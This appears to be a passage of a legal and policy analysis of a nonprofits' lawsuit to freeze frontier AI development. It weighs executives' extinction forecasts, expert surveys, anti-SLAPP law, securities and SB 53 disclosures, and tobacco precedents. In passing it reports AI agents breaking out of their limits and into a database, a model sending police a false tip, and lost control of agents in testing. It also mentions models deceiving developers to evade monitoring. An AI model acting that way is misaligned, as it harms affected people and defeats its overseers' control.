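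Lawyers disagree about how strict *Sargon* is. Wright and Hood (2023), in *Calif. Ruling Got It Wrong On Trial Courts' Gatekeeping Role*, write that it turned trial judges from passive observers of expert testimony into active gatekeepers. Plaintiff Magazine (2013) urged plaintiffs' lawyers to resist any suggestion that it created new requirements. The nonprofits could also point out that *Sargon* was about lost profits, which a company must prove with reasonable certainty, whereas every injunction against future harm depends on a prediction. And because the rule exists partly to protect jurors from impressive numbers, a judge sitting without a jury might admit a doubtful forecast and then give it little weight.

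### What the 25 per cent leaves out

Amodei did not say what would count as things going "really, really badly", so reporters interpreted his forecast in different ways. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) explained p(doom) as the probability that AI destroys humanity. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* interpreted the forecast as covering a wider range of disasters, including serious misuse of AI and threats to "societal systems". Amodei told the interviewer that he hated the term p(doom).

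He gave the other 75 per cent to things going "really, really well", which leaves no room for a mixed outcome. Someone who had calculated the odds would probably have included one. He named no method or company, and nothing in the remark suggests that he meant anything more exact than that catastrophe is unlikely but still far too likely.

The missing time period matters most to a court. As an illustration, if the yearly risk *r* is constant, the chance of getting through *n* years safely is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. For a total risk of 25 per cent, that chance is 0.75, so *r* = 1 − 0.75^(1/*n*). The table shows the yearly risk for three periods Amodei might have had in mind, along with the risk over two years, roughly the time a case like this might take to reach trial.

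| If the 25 per cent covers | Risk each year | Risk over two years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 5.6% | 10.9% |
| 20 years | 1.4% | 2.8% |
| 74 years, to 2100 | 0.4% | 0.8% |

A judge considering a preliminary injunction would look at the last column, where the same forecast can mean about one chance in nine or less than one in a hundred. The real risk is unlikely to be constant. If it increases as AI systems become more capable, less of it falls in the first two years than the table suggests.

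Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, gave a more precise estimate in September 2026, putting the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 per cent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). At a constant rate, 10 per cent over ten years is about 1 per cent a year. Amodei's figure implies a similar annual rate if he was thinking of twenty years, although he may have been including outcomes much less severe than extinction.

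People who repeat a forecast can easily get its time period wrong. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly but then restates it as "by 2030", which makes the implied yearly risk about two and a half times as high.

Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September, wrote of a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI catastrophically and irreversibly "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). He did not put a number on the risk. His statement would be more useful than Amodei's for a preliminary injunction, since the plaintiffs need to show harm that could happen before trial.

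### How much a freeze would change

Even a reliable forecast would not show how much a court-ordered freeze would reduce the total risk, because developers outside the suit would go on working.

The twenty-year case can also illustrate what a freeze might do, using invented effects. If the freeze halved the risk in every year, the total would fall from 25 per cent to about 13. If other developers soon took the defendants' place and the freeze cut each year's risk by only a tenth, the total would be about 23 per cent. If those developers were less careful than the defendants and each year's risk increased by a tenth, the total would rise from 25 per cent to about 27. Amodei's figure is the same in all three cases, so the judge could not use it to choose between them.

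There are reasons to expect others to carry on. In September 2026, President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown because he wants to stay ahead of China, telling reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). China has called the American companies' proposals a "Cold War tactic", according to the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. One expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks getting companies and countries to slow down could be harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear treaties.

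The nonprofits have two good answers. First, a freeze could also slow developers outside the suit, because companies that are behind often copy the leaders' methods. It would also give researchers time to improve safeguards. Second, even a small reduction in an enormous risk is worth a great deal. With about eight billion people alive, lowering the chance of extinction by two percentage points would save 160 million lives on average. But that calculation assumes that "really, really badly" means everyone dies, which Amodei didn't say.

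### What insiders know

The best reason to take the warnings seriously is that the people giving them see unreleased models and internal test results. An outsider who doubts Amodei's forecast has usually seen less of the evidence than he has.

Knowing how a system works is different from knowing what it will do to the world. Shendruk quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that people who forecast AI extinction have no special knowledge, evidence or models that make their hunches better than anyone else's. An insurer can estimate the risk of a plane crash from a century of flights, but there is no such record for extinction. Shendruk adds that religions have been predicting the end of the world for thousands of years and have always been wrong. This argument is weaker, because if one of those predictions had come true, nobody would be left to record it.

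The lack of a record does not make the risk zero. Governments had to plan for nuclear war before anyone had fought one with missiles. But without a record, insiders deserve more trust the closer they stay to what they have observed. Hubinger said in the same post that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. He leads a team that works on this problem, so he would know. His statement describes the company's position today, and it is closer to the plaintiffs' allegation that the companies have "no realistic plan" than any of the complaint's ten quotations. A judge could reasonably give it more weight than his 10 per cent estimate.

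### Agreement between rivals

Companies that compete fiercely have little reason to support one another's alarming claims, so agreement among their staff is striking. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed in July by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, warns of "a real risk" that AI development accelerates beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Alex Turner, who used to work at DeepMind, put it at one in three over ten years, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026).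 Both men co-wrote the DeepMind paper that the plaintiffs quote.

Agreement among AI safety researchers is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached their views separately. If ten witnesses read the same newspaper report of an accident, their matching accounts are little better than one. These researchers read the same arguments and move between the same laboratories. Coxon, for example, had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

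They also agree on less than the plaintiffs need. *Pacing the Frontier* does not estimate the probability of catastrophe. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development, but does not ask anyone to stop now. Christiano's prediction that people would permanently lose control of superintelligence applies only if developers build it without better alignment. The well-known estimates in Shendruk's table range from "more than zero" for Altman to over 95 per cent for Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. People looking at much the same evidence would not differ so much if the evidence settled the question.

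### The marketing argument

Executives rarely criticize their own products, so people tend to believe them when they do. A warning about AI can frighten customers, lead to regulation and give lawyers something to quote. Critics reply that these warnings are advertising, because a machine that could end the world must be extremely powerful, and customers and investors pay for power. Hubinger posted his estimate weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares at a valuation of up to $2 trillion, and Axios reports that many people saw the post as either a terrible blunder or deliberate "fear marketing".

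A related charge is that the companies want regulation that would hurt their competitors, since a large company can afford compliance costs that might ruin a small one. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has accused Amodei of believing that only Anthropic can be trusted to build AI. Fortune (2025) reported that Amodei called this kind of claim "the most outrageous lie" he had ever heard. He said he wanted AI to speed up medicine because his father had died in 2006 of an illness whose cure rate rose from 50 to about 95 per cent within a few years. His answer explains why he is building AI but does not show that his warnings are accurate.

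Public Citizen, one of the plaintiffs, has also questioned the companies' motives. When OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other companies warned in August 2026 of a "limited window" to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks, Public Citizen's *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI ‘Warning’ Letter* accused them of fighting safeguards at the same time. The defendants could quote that to their advantage. But the companies could be hypocritical and still be right about the danger, and Public Citizen was objecting to their lobbying rather than denying the risk.

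Several facts count against the marketing explanation. According to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon, who resigned before he gave his warning, wrote "This is not a marketing stunt" and said executives tend to soften their language for the press. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023, has put the chance of extinction at 10 to 20 per cent. Altman had no AI company to promote when he wrote his blog post in February 2015, which is a good reason to think he meant it.

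Marketing is a more plausible explanation for a boast that AI will soon outperform every scientist than for a senior employee telling potential investors that the company has no plan for controlling its future product. At a Council on Foreign Relations event, the council's president, Michael Froman, told Amodei that a cynic would call Anthropic's mission "all marketing" and asked for specific examples of how it affects the company's decisions. That is a sensible test, because actions that require a sacrifice are harder to fake than words. Anthropic can point to the early version of Claude that it held back in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and to its six-week training delay in November.

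Anthropic could hardly use the marketing argument in its own defence, because it would have to tell the judge that its chief executive exaggerated a deadly risk for money, including in testimony to the Senate. Google or Meta could more easily make that argument about Anthropic.

### Warning and building at the same time

Sceptics also ask why anyone who believes these forecasts would keep building AI. The usual answer is that each developer expects its rivals to continue and thinks the world is safer if it stays in the race. *Pacing the Frontier* describes this competitive pressure. The journalist Amrith Ramkumar said in a PBS NewsHour interview carried by OPB that Coxon blamed competition and the race with China rather than Anthropic in particular. People also take risks they believe are real when they expect a large reward. Musk said in July 2025 that AI would most likely turn out well,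 but that if it did not, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen."

The executives' decision to keep building is weak evidence that they don't mean their warnings, and better evidence that they think the benefits justify the risk. The companies could cite that judgment when a judge weighs harm against usefulness, although the plaintiffs would reply that nobody else agreed to take the risk.

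### What other researchers and forecasters think

The plaintiffs say that independent experts agree with the companies' warnings. Surveys give this claim some support, but the results depend heavily on who answers and what they are asked.

| Who answered | When | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues | Autumn 2023 | Chance that AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 5%, or 10% with one wording |
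| 169 experts and forecasters | 2022 | Chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 | Median 4.75% in the most worried group |
| 59 attendees of a summit on existential risk | February 2026 | Chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | Median 25% |
| Nearly 4,000 AI researchers | Reported in 2026 | "What one thing most worries you" about AI? | About 3% named existential risk |

The research group AI Impacts ran the 2023 survey. Its *FAQ* says the survey asked about extinction or something similar in four ways, and argues that the result is robust because the answers were so close. However, the wording that produced 10 per cent was about people losing control of advanced AI. That is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it should not be more likely than all the ways together. Different people answered each version, but the result still suggests that many respondents had no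 settled number in mind.

Roughly one in seven of the 20,000 or so researchers invited took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined because he thought many of the questions assumed an existential threat, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If other sceptics did the same, the median is too high. People who worry about AI may also have been keener to answer.

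The survey of nearly 4,000 researchers avoided that problem by letting people name their own worries. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, written by the people who ran the survey, reports that most were concerned with everyday problems in how people use AI. Intelligibberish's headline, *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), goes too far. A researcher may think that AI has a 5 per cent chance of causing extinction and still name misinformation as the greatest worry because it is already here, so the two surveys can both be right.

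In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, estimates in nearly every group ranged from zero to about 75 per cent, according to Shendruk. Specialists in existential risk were the most worried group. The superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events such as elections and wars, gave a median of 0.38 per cent. Both groups went on to underestimate how quickly AI would improve at mathematics, so the superforecasters' record on world events may not carry over to AI.

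Only the summit attendees match Amodei's 25 per cent, and they already work on these risks. They at least defined the outcome and the period. Spread over 74 years, their median is about 0.4 per cent a year.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that in the most recent survey, which was about policy, more than half of the AI researchers who took part favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This finding helps the nonprofits because it is close to what they are asking for, but a researcher might want a slowdown because of job losses or cyberattacks rather than extinction.

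Amodei's estimate is therefore about five times the usual answer from AI researchers, though some of the gap may be because "really, really badly" covers more than extinction. Axios notes that almost nobody would accept a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor, and surely almost nobody would accept 5 per cent either. The companies would gain little by persuading a judge that the true figure is 5 per cent rather than 25, and would do better to argue that none of these numbers measures anything.

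### Incidents as proof

The plaintiffs can prove the July attack with logs and witnesses, but lawyers questioning a forecaster can test only the reasoning behind the forecast.

AI incidents are also becoming common enough to count. The AI Incident Database, which Shendruk recommends as a better guide to AI's dangers than p(doom), lists more than 1,600 cases of alleged harm or near harm. They include a self-driving car that hit a child and a deepfake scam that cost an 86-year-old woman nearly $1 million. The database depends on people submitting cases that are already public, so better reporting may explain part of the increase. Most of its entries don't involve a frontier model escaping control.

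For that danger, the companies' own records would be more useful. In *Sargon*, the justices said that a company could base a claim on its actual past profits. An expert could similarly count how often each company's agents broke out of their limits, compare older models with newer ones, and estimate how many break-ins to expect next year. If the rate or the damage increased with each generation, the plaintiffs would have a forecast grounded in past events.

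Using those break-ins to predict human extinction would be much harder. The companies would compare that prediction to Skorheim's projection that a profit of $101,000 would grow to more than $100 million a year. The nonprofits could answer that Skorheim had no evidence of Sargon growing into a giant company, whereas AI systems have become more capable every year. They could add that an agent evading its restrictions is a small version of the failure that Hubinger and Christiano fear. Their expert would still have to show that the developers' safeguards are not improving as quickly as the models.

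## Free speech, required disclosure and the cost of candour

Amodei's Senate testimony and Zuckerberg's essay both concern what the government should do about AI, and American law protects that kind of speech more strongly than almost any other. Besides objecting to the quotations as hearsay or speculation, the companies could therefore argue that the nonprofits are suing them for what they said. California gives defendants a quick way to raise this argument, the anti-SLAPP motion. A SLAPP is a "strategic lawsuit against public participation", such as a property developer's suit against neighbours who criticised a building project at a council meeting.

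### Speech as the wrong and speech as evidence

A judge decides the motion in two steps under section 425.16 of the Code of Civil Procedure. The defendant must first show that a claim arises from protected activity, which includes testimony to a legislature, public statements on matters of public interest, and other conduct that furthers free speech on such matters. If the defendant does, the plaintiff must then show that the claim has at least "minimal merit".

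Each company has sixty days after service to file the motion. Filing normally halts discovery, and a company that wins can recover its legal fees from the plaintiff. If the court denies the motion, the company can usually appeal at once, which pauses the claims. An appeal can take a year or more, and the companies could keep building more capable models during that time.

The leading case on when a claim arises from speech is the California Supreme Court's *Park v. Board of Trustees of the California State University* (2017). Sungho Park, an assistant professor of Korean origin, sued the university for discrimination after it refused him tenure. The university argued that his lawsuit arose from its internal discussions and evaluations of him, which it said were protected. The court unanimously disagreed, holding that a judge can strike a claim only if the speech is itself the wrong the plaintiff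 is suing over, not merely evidence of it. A dean's allegedly prejudiced comments might help prove the university's motive, but Park could have left them out of his complaint and still had a claim.

The justices also discussed an earlier ruling even closer to the AI case. Some clients had lost badly in court because of discovery violations, and their lawyers admitted misconduct in a declaration to the judge. When the clients sued for malpractice, the lawyers argued that the claim arose from the declaration. The Court of Appeal disagreed because the clients were suing over the misconduct, not the admission.

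The nonprofits' complaint looks much like Park's. All five practices on Bot Mutiny's list involve building or releasing something, not making statements. Irreplaceable Education Fund and its co-plaintiffs could delete the ten quotations and still accuse the companies of the same conduct. They may have to prove that the companies knew of the danger, but Amodei's testimony is evidence of that knowledge, just as the dean's comments were evidence of motive. A motion to strike the whole complaint would probably fail.

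The plaintiffs could weaken this position by describing their own loss carelessly, because the judge will look for the conduct that allegedly injured them. If Heat Initiative said that it diverted staff because of Anthropic's share filing, protected speech might become the source of its injury. The group would do better to cite a break-in or a new model.

The companies might also argue that building a language model is conduct that furthers speech. A California appeal court accepted a similar argument from CBS, which was sued for discrimination by a man it had not hired as a weather presenter. The court reasoned that the broadcasts were protected speech and that choosing a presenter furthered it. In *Park*, the justices declined to say whether that ruling was right, and noted that the university had not identified any message of its own that its choice of professors furthered. The companies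 would face the same difficulty with a general-purpose model that writes whatever its users ask for, and their argument is weaker still for an agent that breaks into a database. VandeHei and Allen add that the law is coming to treat chatbots as products rather than speech.

California's attorney general is suing OpenAI partly over its safety reassurances, and he uses its warnings as evidence that it knew of the danger. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising that it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight. He also alleges that it had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. A private plaintiff who sued over the reassurances would risk a motion under the anti-SLAPP statute, but the statute exempts the attorney general when he acts as a public prosecutor.

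### The exemptions

Even if a judge decided that their claims arose from speech, the nonprofits could invoke Section 425.17 of the California Code of Civil Procedure. The legislature wrote it after finding "a disturbing abuse" of anti-SLAPP motions.

The public-interest exemption in California's anti-SLAPP law fits this lawsuit well. The plaintiff must sue solely in the public interest and seek nothing for itself beyond what the public would get, apart from legal fees and penalties. The lawsuit must, if it succeeds, enforce an important right and benefit a large group of people. Private enforcement must also be necessary and cost the plaintiff more than its own stake would justify. In *Club Members for an Honest Election v. Sierra Club*, the California Supreme Court held that the entire action must be in the public interest, so a plaintiff that adds even one claim for private benefit can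 lose the exemption.

The nonprofits want an order that would affect everyone alike, and they ask for no money. Their diverted staff time should not count against them, because they cite it to establish standing, not to seek compensation. The companies could say that private enforcement is unnecessary now that the attorney general has sued, but his suit is only against OpenAI.

The exemption can also protect suits about ordinary business practices. In *Batis v. Dun & Bradstreet Holdings, Inc* (Clifton, 2024), the federal appeals court in California applied it to a proposed class action. Odette Batis sued because a business database used her name and contact details in its free trial without her permission. The exemption would also help the nonprofits because a defendant that loses on this ground has no automatic right to an immediate appeal.

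Section 425.17 also exempts some claims about commercial speech. The defendant must have made factual statements about its own or a competitor's business or products, generally to win sales from customers or people who influence them. In *Simpson Strong-Tie Company, Inc. v. Gore*, a hardware manufacturer sued a lawyer for defamation over a newspaper advertisement telling deck owners that they might have a legal claim if their decks contained galvanized screws. *California Supreme Court Narrowly Construes "Commercial Speech" Exemption to Anti-SLAPP Statute* (Burke and Wilcox, 2010) explains that the California Supreme Court read the exemption narrowly and held that it did not apply. The lawyer was advertising his own services, but his factual claims were about someone else's screws, and he did not compete with the manufacturer.

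Amodei's forecast also fits the exemption poorly, because it is an opinion about the future of AI in general. To make it fit, the nonprofits would have to portray it as a sales pitch, which would undercut their allegation that he was right.

### Testimony and the right to petition

The First Amendment does not generally stop a court from using speech as evidence. In *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993), a case about a racially motivated assault, the US Supreme Court said that prosecutors may use a defendant's words to prove motive or intent. But a year earlier, in *Dawson v. Delaware*, the court held that prosecutors should not have told a sentencing jury about a murderer's membership of a racist prison gang, because it had no bearing on the issues before the jury. The companies could make a similar argument about quotations that reveal little beyond an executive's general outlook, such as Altman's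 remarks about his survival supplies. Amodei's testimony about biological weapons is much more relevant.

Testimony to Congress has further protection under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, named after two Supreme Court antitrust cases from the 1960s. In *Noerr*, railroads had run a publicity campaign for laws that would hurt the trucking industry. The Court held that antitrust law did not forbid them to seek government action, even if they wanted to damage their competitors. Judges have since applied the doctrine to many other kinds of claim. The railroads had appealed to the public as well as to lawmakers, so the doctrine can also cover a policy essay like Zuckerberg's.

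The nonprofits therefore could not ask a judge to hold Anthropic liable for testifying, or Meta for arguing against regulation. But a statement can be admissible even if the speaker is immune from liability for it. In *Pennington*, the Supreme Court noted that a trial judge could still admit evidence of petitioning if it helped to show the purpose and character of other conduct and was not unduly prejudicial. The lead-paint judges relied on the industry's opposition to a 1910 bill in Congress to infer what the manufacturers knew. In *Park*, the California Supreme Court quoted its own 1985 distinction between suing over a privileged communication, as in a defamation case, and suing over conduct that the communication helps to prove.

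The First Amendment would matter more if the order itself restricted speech, for example by forbidding the companies to publish research on recursive self-improvement. As reported, the freeze the nonprofits want does not include such a restriction.

### What companies must tell investors

An executive can turn down an interview, but a company that sells shares to the public has to describe the main risks to its business. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, reported that risk factors took up 93 of the 335 pages of Anthropic's October share filing, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put Anthropic's risk section at 69,800 words and that of Meta's original share filing at 15,600. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*,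 reported that Anthropic's risks include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

Leaving such risks out could expose the company to lawsuits. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors who lose money can sue if a registration statement omits an important fact that it should have contained, and they do not have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. Directors may also be liable unless they can show that they investigated carefully. Congress has shielded many corporate forecasts from such suits, but not forecasts made in an initial public offering.

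Vague wording is not a complete defence either. In 2023 a federal appeals court let investors pursue a claim that Facebook had described misuse of its users' data as only a possibility when it had already happened. Anthropic told investors that more autonomous AI systems might "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention." A company that described such harm as only a possibility after its model had sent a false tip to the police would risk the same claim.

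If Anthropic discloses a risk, the nonprofits can quote it, and if it doesn't, its shareholders may sue. The shareholders are the greater threat, because an omission can make the company liable by itself, while a disclosed risk is one piece of evidence in a lawsuit that the nonprofits would have to win mostly on other grounds. A sensible lawyer would therefore advise Anthropic to disclose. The company could not keep the filing out of evidence by arguing that the law required it, because corporations have no constitutional privilege against self-incrimination.

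Executives sometimes give more specific warnings than securities law requires. According to Ortutay, Amodei warned in September that AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. No rule required him to give a timeframe, but his forecast would help the nonprofits seek a preliminary injunction more than anything they quote from the Form S-1, because much of the danger would come before a trial.

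### What SB 53 adds

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires disclosures about danger to the public. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

| Disclosure | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Framework for managing catastrophic risk | Reviewed at least once a year | The public |
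| Summary of a new model's catastrophic-risk assessments | By the time the model is released | The public |
| Summary of risks from using models inside the company | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | State Office of Emergency Services |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery | State Office of Emergency Services |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has only 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

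The statute's wording could weaken a company's defence in court. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing certain crimes such as cyberattacks without supervision, or escaping human control. Plaintiffs in many kinds of case have to prove that harm was foreseeable, and a company that had reported a risk meeting this definition would already have conceded much of that point.

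SB 53, as enacted, does not bar plaintiffs from using these disclosures, and it expressly preserves existing rights and remedies. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so a journalist cannot use that law to obtain them from the state. But the exemption does not cover discovery, so the nonprofits could ask a company for its own copies. The company would need another reason to refuse, such as protecting trade secrets, and a judge could often address that by ordering the nonprofits to keep the documents confidential. Developers may redact their public reports for security or commercial reasons, but they must keep the full versions for five years, during which a judge could ask to see them.

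Lawmakers have written stronger protections in other fields. Federal law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of damages suits. California's Evidence Code exempts the records of hospital quality-review committees from discovery.

SB 53 also doesn't require developers to report many failures. Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury. Otherwise, a developer generally has to report only a catastrophe, or a model that deceives the developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. California's Attorney General says OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Many of those failures might not meet the statute's definition. He also complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information,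 blog posts and redacted messages. If so, OpenAI was guarded about evidence that would show how serious the problem is.

### Would the lawsuit teach executives to keep quiet?

VandeHei and Allen call candour "good for safety but terrible for litigation", because the companies that warn most honestly create the most evidence that harm was foreseeable. They expect company lawyers to push executives to say less. In the nonprofits' complaint, for example, three of the ten quotations come from Anthropic, which often talks about danger, and none come from Google's executives. Executives who call for a slowdown also have antitrust claims to worry about. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports that chatbot subscribers have brought an antitrust suit over what they allege is an illegal agreement.

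If AI executives stopped discussing risks publicly, lawmakers would lose useful information. Senators could not easily have learned what Amodei told them about AI and biological weapons from anyone outside his company. The effect inside companies could be worse. An engineer who notices that a model is evading its monitoring ought to write to colleagues immediately, without first wondering how the message would look in court. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns, but it cannot ensure that employees write frankly to each other.

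Public Citizen had already argued its side in August 2026, when it attacked the industry's open letter on cyberattacks. The companies had warned that hospitals and water treatment plants were at risk. They asked governments to fund cyber defence and to give hospitals, utilities and local authorities access to defensive AI, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants*. JB Branch, who directs Public Citizen's federal AI policy work, replied that the companies had helped create the danger. Branch argued that if the threat justified urgent government action, it also justified binding rules, independent oversight and accountability.

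Branch is right that a warning does not excuse the conduct it describes. A factory owner who warns the neighbours that a boiler may explode but keeps it running is at least as responsible as one who says nothing. But the silent owner is harder to sue, and Branch's argument does not change that.

Compulsory disclosure limits companies' ability to stay silent, because a large developer cannot lawfully skip its SB 53 reports to avoid creating evidence. The statute also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Only the attorney general can seek the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. In the comments on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a LessWrong post, readers debated whether this prohibition would discourage companies from discussing the subject. One pointed out that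 companies already had reasons to avoid it, and a reply said they could always have more. Another commenter thought the penalty worthwhile if the law also forces companies to make sufficiently detailed statements.

SB 53 cannot compel executives to share their opinions about the end of the world. Losing some of those opinions would matter less than losing test results, which are better evidence and more useful to regulators. There is little sign so far that the lawsuit has silenced anyone. Less than three weeks after the nonprofits sued, Amodei, Altman and Brockman all published proposals for restraining AI development. But they might become more careful if a judge relied on their words in an order against their companies.

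### A rule like section 1151

California already excludes one kind of useful evidence so that people will not be afraid to make things safer. Suppose a customer falls on a loose step and the shop repairs it the next day. Under section 1151 of the Evidence Code, the customer cannot use the repair to prove that the shop was negligent or otherwise at fault. The repair is weak proof of fault, since a careful shopkeeper would also fix a step that nobody had known was loose. The customer may still use the repair as evidence for other purposes, such as showing that a repair was possible.

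OpenAI could invoke section 1151 if the nonprofits used its pause in training, or safeguards it added after the July attack, to prove that it had been careless. The nonprofits could still argue that the pause shows a freeze is practicable. The section fits Anthropic's training delay less well, because Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. It does not cover the ten warnings in the complaint, because eight came before the July attack and the other two, Zuckerberg's essay and Anthropic's filing, were not safety measures that could have prevented it.

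Whether California should have a similar rule for warnings depends partly on how much the rule would change behaviour. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the California Supreme Court refused to apply section 1151 to strict liability claims over defective products. The justices thought a mass manufacturer would not leave a defect in place, and risk many more lawsuits, just to keep evidence of a repair out of court. The fear of creating evidence may have more influence on warnings, because an executive who stops talking about danger does not cause more accidents in any obvious way.

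The stronger objection is that a warning is much better evidence than a repair. Fixing a step afterwards reveals little about what the shopkeeper knew beforehand, but a warning may be the best available proof of what a company knew. A broad exclusion would let a company announce a danger, go ahead anyway and then keep the announcement out of evidence. In the lead-paint case, such a rule might have kept the judges from considering the Sherwin-Williams magazine article.

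A narrower rule would be easier to defend. The legislature could stop plaintiffs from proving fault with the confidential reports that SB 53 requires, but still let them obtain the underlying logs and test results. Similarly, American pilots can report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally may not use those reports to punish them, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. The rule would encourage developers to report failures to the state promptly and in detail. The nonprofits could still use all ten of their quotations, since none comes from a confidential report.

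## How courts have treated companies' own words about danger

American courts have often dealt with companies that denied a danger in public while their own staff discussed it in private. The nonprofits make a less familiar accusation, that the AI companies announced a danger and carried on anyway. State attorneys general are now making both kinds of accusation against OpenAI. A group of chatbot subscribers alleges that AI leaders' calls for caution are part of an illegal deal.

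| Case | Plaintiff | Statements used | Purpose | Legal claim | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *United States v. Philip Morris* | US government | Private memos on cancer and nicotine, compared with public denials | To prove the companies lied | Racketeering through fraud | Government won in 2006 |
| *K.G.M. v. Meta* | A 20-year-old user | Internal documents about young users | To prove Meta and YouTube knew of the harm | Negligence, failure to warn | Jury awarded $6 million in March 2026 |
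| *New Mexico v. Meta* | State | Safety assurances, compared with internal research | To prove deception | Consumer protection | Jury set $375 million in penalties in March 2026 |
| *California v. OpenAI* | State | Warnings about cyberattacks, promises of safe testing, admitted losses of control | To prove knowledge and deception | UCL, public nuisance | Filed 16 November 2026 |
| *Florida v. OpenAI* | State | Altman's remarks on extinction, OpenAI's calls for a slowdown | To prove knowledge and support an injunction | Consumer protection, negligence, product liability, fraud, public nuisance | Injunction motion pending |
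| Subscribers' antitrust suit | Four chatbot users | Amodei's essay and his rivals' replies | To prove an agreement to slow down | Antitrust | Filed 18 September 2026 |
| *Musk v. OpenAI* | Elon Musk | Founders' promises about OpenAI's mission | To prove OpenAI had to remain a charity | Breach of charitable trust, unjust enrichment | Jury found in May 2026 that he sued too late |

### Tobacco companies' private memos

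The US government sued the main cigarette makers in 1999, and Judge Gladys Kessler heard the case in Washington without a jury. Her 2006 decision in *United States v. Philip Morris* runs to more than 1,600 pages, many of which compare what the companies told the public with what their own staff were writing.

In January 1954, tobacco companies placed "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They said they did not believe their products were harmful and promised to put people's health above everything else. A year earlier, a chemist at R. J. Reynolds had reviewed the research and found that it tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In 1963, the general counsel of Brown & Williamson wrote that nicotine was addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it. Yet in 1994, the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress that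 they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

Kessler ruled that the companies had carried on a fraud for about fifty years, violating the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO). Congress wrote RICO with organized crime in mind, but it also covers a pattern of fraud. The memos mattered so much because fraud requires a lie, so an honest mistake about cancer would not have been enough.

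A federal appeals court upheld most of the decision in 2009. The companies had objected that Kessler found intent to defraud by combining what different employees knew. The appeals judges thought it reasonable to infer that the executives who issued the denials knew the statements were false. They also held that the First Amendment does not protect deliberate fraud. The nonprofits would have less trouble showing what Anthropic's leadership believed, because its chief executive gave the warnings himself.

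*Philip Morris* is not a precedent, however, for halting an industry based on what its own documents reveal. Kessler found that smoking killed hundreds of thousands of Americans a year, but she did not stop the companies from selling cigarettes. She banned descriptions such as "light" and "low tar" and ordered the companies to publish corrections, which they fought over until 2017. Under RICO, she could only prevent future violations, and the violation was deceiving people about cigarettes, not selling them. The nonprofits claim that developing more capable AI is itself unlawful, so a ban on development would at least match the wrong they allege.

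### Two verdicts against Meta

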